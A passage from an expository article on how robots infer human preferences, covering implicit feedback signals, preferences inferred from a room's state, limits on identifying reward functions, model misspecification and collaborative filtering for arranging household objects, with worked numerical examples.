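A decoder's accuracy can also make it sound more reliable than it is. Suppose 10 out of 100 movements are mistakes and the decoder classifies 80% of both the mistakes and the good movements correctly. It would flag 8 of the mistakes but also 18 of the 90 good movements, so only about 31% of its alarms would be correct. This arm trained for 150,000 time steps, so it could average out many such errors. With only three pizzas, a robot would have far less chance to do so. Even from a correct alarm, the robot learns only that something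 went wrong, not what the person would have preferred.

### One signal, different people

Both the facial network and the EEG decoder apply what they learned from one group of people to someone new, but the same signal may mean different things in different people. For example, one cook might frown at the robot's mistakes and another whenever they concentrate. Fitting a separate rationality coefficient to each person wouldn't solve this, because β represents how reliable a signal is, not what it means. Cui and colleagues expect networks trained for a specific user to do better, but their training method requires knowing what that user wants.

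*Interaction-grounded learning* avoids that requirement. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to individual users of recommender systems, where a click may mean interest for one user and something else for another. The system varies its actions and looks for reactions that depend on which action it took. It assumes that, for a given user and situation, an action affects the reaction only through the user's satisfaction. If so, a reaction that helps identify the action also carries information about satisfaction.

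In the kitchen, a robot could bring the cheese first for some pizzas and the sauce first for others. If the cook frowns equally often either way, the robot can ignore the frowns. If she hums after getting the cheese but hardly ever after getting the sauce, her humming carries information about which she prefers. The robot still can't tell whether she hums from pleasure or irritation, so the method needs more information, such as a signal already known to be negative, perhaps sending a tub back.

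Maghakian and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on data from working recommender systems, which have far more interactions than a kitchen robot would. The method's main assumption may also be less realistic for robots. If the cook flinches whenever the arm swings close to her face, she is reacting to the movement, whether or not she wanted the cheese.

### A room that someone has arranged

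A robot can learn what people want from the state of a room, even when nobody is there. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been using a room before the robot arrives, so its state already reflects their preferences. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its way. The intact vase suggests that Alice cares about it, because she has been walking around the room and might well have broken it by now if she didn't.

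The likelihood of the observed room is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

where s₀ is the state the robot finds and θ is the list of weights in Alice's reward function. The sum runs over every history τ that could have ended in s₀. The probability of a history is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability that Alice chose each action and that each action had the effect it did. Her choices follow a Boltzmann-rational model that takes future rewards into account. The robot then searches for the weights that best explain the room, with a prior on θ to restrain the estimate.

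Suppose the shortest way across the room goes through the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she takes that route half the time, and if she does care, she avoids it 95% of the time. After one crossing, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.66. If the vase is still intact after five crossings, the probability is 0.96, because an indifferent Alice would have left it intact only about 3% of the time. An untouched vase is stronger evidence the longer someone has lived around it. A robot can learn little from the room about whether Alice likes walking on the carpet, since the room would look the same either way.

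Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. A simpler method, penalising the robot for any change it observes, also protects the vase. But in a room with a moving toy train, a robot with this penalty immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The robot that reasoned about Alice's past left the train alone. In another test, it found two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more without being told to. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether that is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

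The method can also miss a preference completely. When the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which the vase had been in her way. In a test with batteries, one battery was missing and the toy train was running, and the robot could hardly distinguish a wish to keep the train running from a dislike of batteries.

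The robot also has to estimate how long Alice has been in the room. If its estimate is too long, it still learns what not to break, but it infers that Alice isn't interested in apples, because she picked only two in that time.

These tests gave the robot hand-written features and full knowledge of what every action does. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) relaxed both conditions by using neural networks to represent states and infer the actions that probably led to them. In a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state, but that state came from a program that already performed the skill optimally, not from a person.

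A real room may not reflect one person's preferences, because several people may have arranged it, and someone in a hurry may have left things where nobody wants them. Even so, collaborative filtering can treat the arrangement of a half-filled shelf as a set of known preferences and use them to predict where other objects should go.

### A common formula

Applying the Boltzmann formula to pushes and rooms takes one more step, because a reward function scores robot behaviour, and a push or a tidy room isn't robot behaviour. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each option a person has into behaviour that the reward function can score:

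P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set C, as before. If an option corresponds to several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

| Signal | Options in C | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the arm | Every push the person could have made | The planned path, bent by that push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stopping now or carrying on |
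| Praise or criticism | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did or what the person expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The histories that could have led to that state |

Jeon and colleagues call a choice "implicit" when its options are not listed. If a robot shows someone two paths and asks which is better, the choice is explicit. If someone pushes the robot's arm, the choice is implicit, because nobody has listed the other pushes they could have made. Whether the person means to teach the robot doesn't matter, so a deliberate demonstration is an implicit choice in this sense, even though the person gives it as explicit feedback.

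A robot can also use a common formula to combine these signals, much as PIE combines actions and button presses. For example, an intact vase and a person's push to move the robot away from a shelf could both be evidence that the person is worried about breakages.

The formula suits facial reactions and brain signals less well. People don't choose to produce an error-related potential in order to improve the robot's behaviour, so a decoder has to learn from recordings what the signal means. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will not fit every kind of feedback.

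They also apply it to the choice between types of feedback. If someone switches the robot off instead of pushing its arm, that suggests a push would not have been enough. But that inference fails if the arm was out of reach, just as nothing can be inferred from someone taking the cheese while the sauce is in storage.

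## Can behaviour ever settle what a person prefers?

Many household habits can be misread in this way. Suppose someone always puts heavy pans on the low shelf. They may like them there. Or they may have a bad shoulder, and would keep the pans on the top shelf, closer to the stove, if lifting them didn't hurt. Or they may want the pans on the top shelf, but it's full.

Each explanation calls for different help. A robot should leave the pans low for someone who likes them there. For someone with a bad shoulder, it could put the pans on the top shelf and fetch them down when needed. For someone whose top shelf is full, it could clear some space. Watching the person put another hundred pans on the low shelf wouldn't help the robot choose, because all three explanations predict that behaviour.

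A reward function is *identifiable* if the available kind of data, in unlimited amounts, could single it out. Behaviour can fail to do this for three separate reasons. Several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well, even if the person is perfectly rational. The robot may not know how rational the person is. Its model of how people choose may also be wrong.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

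The simplest case is a reward function that gives every outcome the same score. Every action is then optimal, so this reward function fits anything a rational person does. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, it doesn't fit the pans example, because someone who didn't care where the pans went would use both shelves at random.

That model can't exclude *potential-based shaping*, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) describes. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. A person then behaves the same way under a reward function R and under

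R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now.

For example, let Φ be 10 while the person is holding a pan and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Picking up a pan then adds 9 to the reward. Putting it down on the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the moment of picking it up. The two cancel wherever the person puts the pan, so no amount of watching could reveal whether they enjoy picking up pans and dislike putting them down. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows more generally that, in a closely related model of noisy choice, even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves Φ undetermined.

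This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because the same plans remain best after shaping, even in a new kitchen, as long as the robot uses the same γ. Scale is also ambiguous, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The scale doesn't affect which plan is best for one person, but it matters if the robot has to weigh that person's wishes against someone else's.

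A more serious ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose one in ten pans placed on the top shelf slides off, and a person avoids that shelf as if placing a pan there had an average reward of −1. They may hate falling pans, with a reward of −10 per fall, or they may dislike having pans up there, with a reward of −1 whether or not the pan falls. Both reward functions have the same average, so they predict the same behaviour.

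Now someone fits a rail, and the pans stop falling. The first reward function no longer penalises using the top shelf, while the second still applies a penalty of 1. If the first is correct, a robot that had learned the second would keep avoiding a shelf that the person would now be happy to use.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, behaviour in the old one puts no limit on the average reward the robot might assign to that action. The proof needs a reward function that can depend on an action's outcome, as the one for falling pans does.

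### Wants and rationality

The argument so far assumes that people choose sensibly, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a robot could learn without that assumption.

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns what they want into what they do. The planner includes all their reasoning, biases and mistakes.
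2. The most a robot could learn by watching is the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every possible situation.
3. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if p(R) = π. For every reward function, some planner meets this condition, if only one that ignores R and produces π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. But some absurd combinations of planner and reward function are about as simple as any that fit.
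5. The robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them.

The fourth step is the surprising one. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with three "degenerate" pairs:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person with the pans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing and use the low shelf regardless |
| Always picks the best action | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do |
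| Always picks the worst action | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They are perfectly anti-rational and hate everything they do |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each pair in the table adds very little to that program. A realistic account of a person would have to add much more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

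The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments. The claim also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, because someone could design a language with a very short name for the realistic account.

Even without that conjecture, a robot can't use simplicity to tell a realistic pair from one with the opposite reward function. If R is replaced with −R, and the planner p with one that treats every reward function the way p would treat its negative, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is identical, and the program is hardly any longer.

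*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that the choice between theories with identical predictions is irrelevant to prediction, so it doesn't matter which of these accounts we use to predict what someone will do. But a robot has to act on the reward function, and if it accepted the reversed account, it would put the pans anywhere except where the person puts them.

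Reversed preferences can also be quite believable. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and Alice is acting rationally on her beliefs in both cases. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, though Armstrong and Mindermann add that anyone who interprets her play is already assuming a great deal about people.

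Assumptions about people's preferences that their behaviour cannot confirm are called *normative*. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. The methods in the previous sections also make a normative assumption. The Boltzmann-rational model takes β to be positive, which excludes the anti-rational person before the robot has seen any data. That seems a safe assumption about people putting away pans, but nothing the robot observes could confirm it.

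### When the model of the person is wrong

A robot can correctly assume that people mostly pursue what they want and still be wrong about the details, such as which options a person had. It makes this mistake if it doesn't know that the top shelf is full. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such mistakes and finds that, in the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person prefers.

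That can easily happen with the pans. Suppose the robot thinks the top shelf has room and weighs "wants pans low" against "wants pans high" as in the cheese example, with β = 1 and an even prior. After seeing the person put five pans low, the robot is 99% sure that they want them there, although they want them high and the top shelf is full.

Wrong assumptions about how people plan can do similar damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational impaired inference about their preferences far more than the bias itself did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

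No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the preferences a robot infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that the distortion can be large in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward function the robot would get badly wrong. Hong and colleagues construct this person by making the behaviour depart from the model at precisely the recorded actions, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

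The good news is a limit on the error under a further condition:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D measures how much the person's choices differ from the model's, on average, across the situations the person meets. The number c depends on how sharply behaviour changes with the reward. The condition, *strong log-concavity*, means roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but also gave a simple navigation problem where it fails.

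The researchers then tested the idea in small grid worlds and a moon-landing game. Some of their simulated people cared too little about later rewards, and others misjudged the effects of their actions. The errors in the inferred rewards were small whenever the errors in the robot's model of the person were small. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed short of the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually shifted the robot's model from an expert pilot towards the imitation. As the model improved, the robot estimated the pad's location more accurately.

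This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number. The researchers also improved its model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to explain, which a designer usually can't do.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between reward functions. A reward of 0.01 for the low shelf is very close to −0.01, but the two lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate compare how two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1. At 0.5, the reward functions are almost unrelated.

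They prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions, makes it impossible to guarantee an inference error below 0.5 by this measure.

Shaping explains how a tiny error can have such a large effect. Suppose the true γ is 0.9 and the robot assumes 0.89. The robot can then add a bonus of 890 for picking up a pan and a penalty of 1,000 for putting it down on the next step. Its reward function will fit the person's behaviour as well as before, because the penalty, discounted by 0.89, cancels the bonus. With the true γ, the penalty is worth 900, so putting away each pan loses 10, which would outweigh a preference of 1 for the low shelf. A robot planning with this reward function and the correct γ would leave the pans in the sink.

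A wrong β is less serious in this theory because, with unlimited data, it only rescales the reward. However, it did increase PIE's errors when the robot had ten pizzas to learn from.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate prove what could go wrong when the robot considers every possible reward function, including ones with huge bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Hong and colleagues' landing robot could not represent such a bonus. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their results, provided that the true one is still in the set. PIE's eight weights restrict the set in this way, as does a prior that favours small rewards.

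The drawback is a greater risk of leaving out something the person cares about, as PIE would with the messy tubs. A robot that has a feature for shelf height but none for the effort of lifting will attribute all of the person's choices to height, and the mistake will appear only when the robot starts doing the lifting.

### Telling the explanations apart

To find out why the pans are on the low shelf, a robot needs a situation in which the explanations predict different things:

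| New observation | Likes pans low | Bad shoulder | Full top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person puts away more pans | Low | Low | Low |
| Someone clears the top shelf first | Low | Low | Top |
| With space on the top shelf, the robot offers to lift the pans up and fetch them down | Low | Top | Top |

The offer to fetch the pans down is important because someone with a bad shoulder wouldn't want the robot to put a pan where they would have to lift it down themselves.

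Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations, and each one's predictions come true 90% of the time. The top shelf is now clear, and the person still puts a pan on the low one. The probabilities become 0.47 for a preference, 0.47 for a bad shoulder and 0.05 for a full shelf. The robot then offers to do the lifting, and the person points to the top shelf. The probability of a bad shoulder rises to 0.82, and the other two are now 0.09 each.

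Observing people in several environments works the same way for reward functions in general. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects across the training environments, the learned reward will carry over to new ones, even if the data don't identify it completely. This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because their robot already knows what the person would do in every environment. For example, an anti-rational person who hates having pans on the low shelf would match the first column of the table in every row.

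The robot could also ask, "If I did the lifting, where would you like these?" Skalse and colleagues show that asking can in principle settle much more than watching. If people compare short pieces of behaviour often enough, and their mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, the comparisons reveal the whole reward function except for events that can't happen. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because how often someone picks the worse of two options shows how close the two are in value.

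Answers to questions are still behaviour, and an anti-rational person would presumably lie. But it is easier to accept that people usually mean what they say about pans than to accept a formula for how they choose shelves. That assumption can also fail, as it did with the drivers who misjudged their own driving style.

Designers can test some assumptions about people in separate tasks where they already know what the person wants. If people who are paid to reach a distant reward keep stopping at a nearer one, a robot has evidence that they are short-sighted and can allow for it later. PIE's practice pizza had a similar purpose.

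The weak point is that people may plan differently in the test than at home. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to build known biases into the model, such as overvaluing immediate rewards or avoiding risk. They also report that an attempt to learn people's biases from data, separately from their rewards, ran into serious practical difficulties. They expect more accurate models to reduce the error but never to remove it entirely.

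### Features that depend on context

Sometimes a person seems to change their mind when only the circumstances have changed. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot that may pass over a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The person values safety equally in both cases, but the heat changes how much the distance to the stove matters.

Their method learns this separately, by turning each feature φ into a *calibrated feature* φ′ that also depends on the rest of the situation:

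reward = Σ wᵢ × φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

The weights w represent what the person cares about and stay the same. When the stove is off, φ′ should give every distance from the stove the same value. To learn φ′, the robot shows the person two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as that distance. The person can also answer that they are equal, so the robot can learn when the feature doesn't matter.

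With simulated users, this method needed about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as methods that learn the effects of context indirectly. It was also up to 15% more accurate when the robot could ask only five to ten such questions. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features in a task.

In one study, 12 people each taught a robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the distance to keep from the stove. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones. The ratings improved significantly between 25 and 50 questions per feature, then levelled off. Participants only inspected the results on a screen, so the study doesn't show how they would feel about a robot acting on those results. Fifty questions per feature is also a lot for someone to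 answer while cooking.

For the pans, a calibrated feature could make shelf height matter when the person does the lifting and not when the robot does. A robot that learned this would avoid mistaking the effect of a bad shoulder for a fixed rule about shelves. But if the robot's description of the kitchen doesn't include who will fetch the pan, the robot can't learn that this matters, however many questions it asks about height. The method also needs someone to supply sensible features to start with.

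### What data about other people can and can't fix

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also found that six of the 12 participants had broadly the same preference about how far a sharp utensil should stay from a person, while the other six had five variations of it between them. A population prior could give a robot a reasonable first guess here, though it would be wrong for many individuals.

Data about other people can narrow the possibilities for the pans too. If most people with room on both shelves keep heavy pans low, a preference becomes the more likely explanation when a new person does the same, even before the robot clears a shelf. Other homes also add some of the variety that a single home lacks, since some have empty top shelves and some have residents strong enough to lift any pan. If the robot records those differences, it can learn from other people's choices how much space and strength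 usually matter.

If a robot makes the same mistake about everyone, data from more people won't correct it. Suppose it watches 100 homes where heavy pans go on the low shelf. In 30 of them, people like the pans there. In the other 70, they would rather use the top shelf but have bad shoulders or no space. A robot that assumes everyone has a free choice will learn a prior close to 1 for "likes pans low", when the right figure is 0.3. Another 1,000 homes like these would only make it more confident in the wrong figure. If the top shelf were full in only two or three homes, data from the other homes would outweigh the error.

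Other people's behaviour can't limit the imaginary bonus for picking up a pan either, because shaping changes nobody's behaviour. Their behaviour also can't rule out the anti-rational reading, because a robot that took everyone to be anti-rational could learn a consistent population prior with every preference reversed.

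## How does collaborative filtering predict a preference the robot has never observed?

A robot has usually observed only some of a person's preferences. In a half-filled kitchen, for example, it can see that someone keeps the tea next to the sugar. If a new jar of honey arrives, the robot has never seen where this person keeps honey. But it may have data on where other people put honey, including some who also keep tea next to sugar.

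Collaborative filtering uses overlap between people's tastes. The simplest version finds a few people whose known tastes match a customer's and recommends what they liked. *Matrix factorisation*, which describes each person and each item by a short list of learned numbers, predicts preferences more accurately. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, cite the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, as the evidence.

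*Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applies matrix factorisation to tidying up. The robot has to sort groceries onto shelves, or toys into boxes, the way a particular person would.

### A table of pairs and people

A film site can keep a table of viewers and films because each film is the same for every viewer. Shelves differ between homes, so knowing what one person keeps in their top left cupboard doesn't help a robot organize a kitchen that doesn't have one.

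Abdo and colleagues avoid this problem by recording which objects go together instead of where they go. In their *ratings matrix*, each row is a pair of objects and each column is a person. The entry r_ij is 1 if person j wants the two objects of pair i in the same container and 0 if not, with values in between for people who are unsure. An invented example with four people might look like this:

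| Pair | Ana | Ben | Chloe | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and honey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tea and sugar | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
| Pasta and rice | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Salt and pepper | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |

The robot has to fill in the question marks. The new person agrees with Ana about coffee and honey, so the robot can reasonably guess that they also agree with her about tea and sugar. For salt and pepper, the robot doesn't need to find a similar person, because everyone who answered keeps them together.

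Real matrices are much bigger, and a much larger share of their entries is missing. A set of n objects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 26 toys make 325 pairs, and few people would answer a question about every pair.

### From factors to a prediction

The method predicts a missing rating with

r̂_ij = μ + b_i + b_j + s_i · t_j

The first three terms are offsets. μ is the average rating in the matrix. b_i is how much more or less often people put pair i together than other pairs, so it is high for salt and pepper and low for sugar and tuna. b_j is how readily person j puts things together in general.

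b_j partly depends on how many boxes a person has. Someone who divides 26 toys about equally among four boxes puts 22% of the pairs together, while someone who divides them about equally among six puts only 14% together. The second person would get a lower b_j even if the two had identical ideas about which toys are alike.

The final term represents personal taste. It is the dot product of the pair's factor vector, s_i, and the person's factor vector, t_j, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This term raises the predicted rating above the offsets when the vectors point the same way and lowers it when they point in opposite directions.

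Take a pair with b_i = 0.1 and s = (0.5, −0.2), in a matrix where μ = 0.4. Two people both have b_j = −0.05, so the offsets come to 0.45 for each of them. The first has t = (0.6, 0.1):

0.45 + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.2 × 0.1) = 0.73

The second has t = (−0.6, 0.1):

0.45 + (0.5 × −0.6) + (−0.2 × 0.1) = 0.13

The robot would put the pair together for the first person and apart for the second. Without the factors, it would predict 0.45 for both people and arrange the pair wrongly for one of them.

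Nobody tells the program what the factors mean. It finds all the offsets and factors at once by making this total, taken over every known rating, as small as possible:

loss = Σ [ (r_ij − r̂_ij)² + (λ/2) × (b_i² + b_j² + |s_i|² + |t_j|²) ]

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second, the *regulariser*, penalises large offsets and factors, and λ sets how heavily. The program starts with a guess for every offset and factor, then repeatedly adjusts them all in the direction that lowers the loss.

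Some patterns in the results are easy to recognise afterwards. When the researchers plotted the factor vectors of people who had sorted toys, one cluster contained people who kept all the building blocks in one box, and another contained people who separated ordinary bricks, car-shaped blocks and the rest. In the grocery data, the pairs closest to the pair "pasta and tomato sauce" included "pancakes and maple syrup" and "cereal and honey". Apparently many people put foods together if they eat them together, and the program found this pattern without any information about meals.

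A single factor means little by itself, though, because the predictions depend only on how the factors combine. If the first number in every pair's and every person's vector changed sign, all the predictions would stay the same.

### Adding a new person

To predict a new person's preferences, the robot needs to know at least one of them already. These known preferences are called *probes*. Abdo and colleagues keep μ and the numbers for every pair fixed and fit only the new person's offset and factor vector, because one extra person hardly changes what the matrix shows about pasta and rice. This takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, compared with about 4 seconds to relearn the whole matrix with the new column included, so the robot can repeat it whenever it learns something new about the person.

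A simplified case with one factor and no personal offset shows what the fitting does. Say people in general give coffee and honey a rating of 0.5, and the pair's factor is s = 0.5. The new person says yes, a rating of 1. The best value of t is then

t = s × (1 − 0.5) / (s² + λ/2) = 0.25 / (0.25 + λ/2)

With λ = 0.01, t = 0.98. If tea and sugar have a usual rating of 0.4 and a factor of 0.6, the robot now predicts a rating of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.99 for this person. The usual rating meant that tea and sugar probably belong apart, but the robot now predicts with near certainty that they belong together, even though it has never seen this person touch either.

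The regulariser works like a population prior. A person whose offset and factors are all zero gets the usual rating for every pair, and the penalty pulls each new person's predictions towards those ratings. With λ = 0.5, the pull would be stronger, so t would be only 0.5 and the prediction for tea and sugar would be 0.70. Abdo and colleagues used 0.01 in their main experiments. This pull is weak, so one careless answer can shift the predictions a long way until further probes correct them.

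### Why more factors can make predictions worse

With more factors, the program can represent finer differences between people and match the ratings used for fitting at least as closely. But more factors can also cause *overfitting*, where the program fits accidents in those ratings and becomes worse at predicting ratings it hasn't seen.

Adding factors makes it easier for the program to fit accidental ratings. The grocery data contain 37,597 ratings of 179 pairs by 1,284 people. For each pair and each person, the program has to learn one offset plus one number per factor. With three factors, the number the researchers mostly used, that makes about 5,900 numbers, so there are more than six ratings for each. With 25 factors, it makes about 38,000, which is more than the number of ratings. If one person clicked "yes" to sugar and tuna by mistake, the program could use a spare factor to reproduce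 the mistake, which would then affect its predictions for pairs with similar factors.

The problem is worse for a new person with few probes. With three factors and an offset, the robot has four numbers to find, so four well-chosen answers can roughly determine them. With nine factors, it has ten numbers to find, and infinitely many combinations fit the same four answers perfectly but give different predictions for the other pairs. The regulariser picks the combination with the smallest numbers, but the four answers don't show that it predicts better than the others.

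Using few factors also has a drawback, because it assumes that a handful of patterns explains how people differ. If only one person in the system arranges groceries by packet colour, their preferences would be hard to describe, however many questions they answered.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot that can ask only a few questions shouldn't waste one on salt and pepper, because almost everyone gives the same answer. Asking about both coffee with honey and tea with sugar is nearly as wasteful, because people tend to rate those two pairs alike.

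The robot can choose its questions better by using the pairs' factor vectors. To ask P questions, it groups pairs with similar vectors into P clusters and asks about one random pair from each, so the questions cover different aspects of taste. In the toy experiment, this tended to select pairs that divided people into groups with different preferences, and a person's answer about such a pair indicates which group they belong to.

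### Objects that nobody has rated

Factorisation can't help with an object that isn't in the matrix, because none of its pairs has a factor vector. For these cases, Abdo and colleagues use the product categories of online shops. In one such hierarchy, canned tuna comes directly under "canned foods", while canned beans are a level further down, under "vegetables". The similarity of two products a and b is

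ρ(a, b) = depth of their lowest shared category / average depth of a and b

If the top of the hierarchy has depth 0, "canned foods" has depth 1, tuna has depth 2 and beans have depth 3. The similarity of tuna and beans is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. Salt and pepper, both at depth 3 under "spices and herbs" at depth 2, have a similarity of 2 / 3 = 0.67.

Similarity alone would make the robot tidy like a shop. To keep the person's own habits in the prediction, the method looks at how they treat products similar to the new one, and how far that departs from the shop's categories. For a new object n and a familiar object k,

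predicted rating = ρ(n, k) + Σ ρ(n, l) × (r(l, k) − ρ(l, k)) / Σ ρ(n, l)

where both sums run over the familiar objects l whose rating with k the robot knows or has already predicted.

Suppose salt is new, and the robot wants to know whether it belongs with the coffee. The shop's hierarchy puts coffee in an entirely different branch from condiments, so the similarity of coffee to all of them is 0. This person, however, keeps the pepper with the coffee, perhaps because both are near the stove, and keeps the vinegar elsewhere. If salt has a similarity of 0.67 to pepper and 0.4 to vinegar, the prediction is

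0 + (0.67 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.67 + 0.4) = 0.63

The robot would lean towards putting the salt with the coffee, which no shop would do.

Different shops organise their products differently, so the robot combines several hierarchies. It checks how well each one predicts the ratings it already has for the person, gives more weight to the better predictors, and ignores any that fall below a threshold. Combining hierarchies helped with rice, because one shop's hierarchy showed no link between rice and any familiar product, but two others linked it to pasta.

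### Turning pairs into shelves

The robot must still turn the predicted ratings for pairs of objects into an arrangement, and those ratings can conflict. For example, a person may want pasta placed with rice and with tomato sauce, but want rice and tomato sauce kept apart, and no arrangement can satisfy all three preferences.

Abdo and colleagues treat the objects as points in a network, with a link between each pair. The strength of each link is the predicted rating for that pair. Putting two objects on different shelves cuts the link between them. The best arrangement for a given number of shelves is the one that minimizes the total strength of the cut links.

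Say the predicted ratings are 0.9 for pasta and rice, 0.7 for pasta and sauce, and 0.1 for rice and sauce, and the robot has two shelves to fill:

| Alone on one shelf | Links cut | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | Pasta–sauce, rice–sauce | 0.8 |
| Rice | Pasta–rice, rice–sauce | 1.0 |
| Pasta | Pasta–rice, pasta–sauce | 1.6 |

So the sauce goes on a shelf by itself. This violates the weaker of the person's two conflicting preferences.

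With three items, a robot can check every option. With dozens, there are far too many, and no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. *Spectral clustering* finds a good one by turning the network into a map on which strongly linked objects lie close together. In its simplest form, it starts from the matrix

L = D − W

where W contains the predicted ratings and D has each object's total rating on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues provide the coordinates. In this example, the first eigenvector gives all three items the same coordinate, which separates nothing. The second puts rice at 0.65, pasta at 0.10 and sauce at −0.75. Pasta is closer to rice than to sauce, so a standard program for grouping nearby points puts pasta and rice together, as the table does.

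The robot also has to decide how many shelves to use. It counts the eigenvalues of L that are zero and uses that many shelves, up to the number available. This works because L has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each group in the network that has no links to the others. Minimizing the links cut can't determine the number of shelves, because putting everything on one shelf cuts none.

Some arrangements can't be described by rating pairs of objects. A rating for "spoon and plate" can't show that each spoon should go with one plate and stay away from the others. *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023) tested the method on artificial scenes that followed fixed rules, after telling it which rule applied. The method got 89% to 93% of scenes entirely right when the rule was to put similar things together, across three kinds of similarity. When the rule was to put one of everything in each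 box, as in packing lunches, it got none right and misplaced about 15 objects per scene. Real arrangements have also proved harder than grouping by similarity. On a 2025 benchmark by Ramachandruni and Chernova, *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, the method put only 28% of objects where the person had.

The groups also don't specify which shelf each group belongs on. That hardly matters with identical empty boxes, but it does in a kitchen with a fridge. Brawner and Littman, in *Learning User's Preferred Household Organization via Collaborative Filtering Methods*, asked online workers to assign 111 items to numbered drawers, cupboards and other places in pictures of four kitchens. They adapted the method to put each item in the location that held its best predicted match. This worked well once the program had the locations of a quarter of a person's items. With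 no items to go on, every location got the same score, so the program chose at random.

### Sorting toys

The results for toys come from 15 people who each sorted 26 toys, including plush animals, cars, books and building blocks, into up to six boxes. Pairs of toys in the same box counted as 1 and all other pairs as 0.

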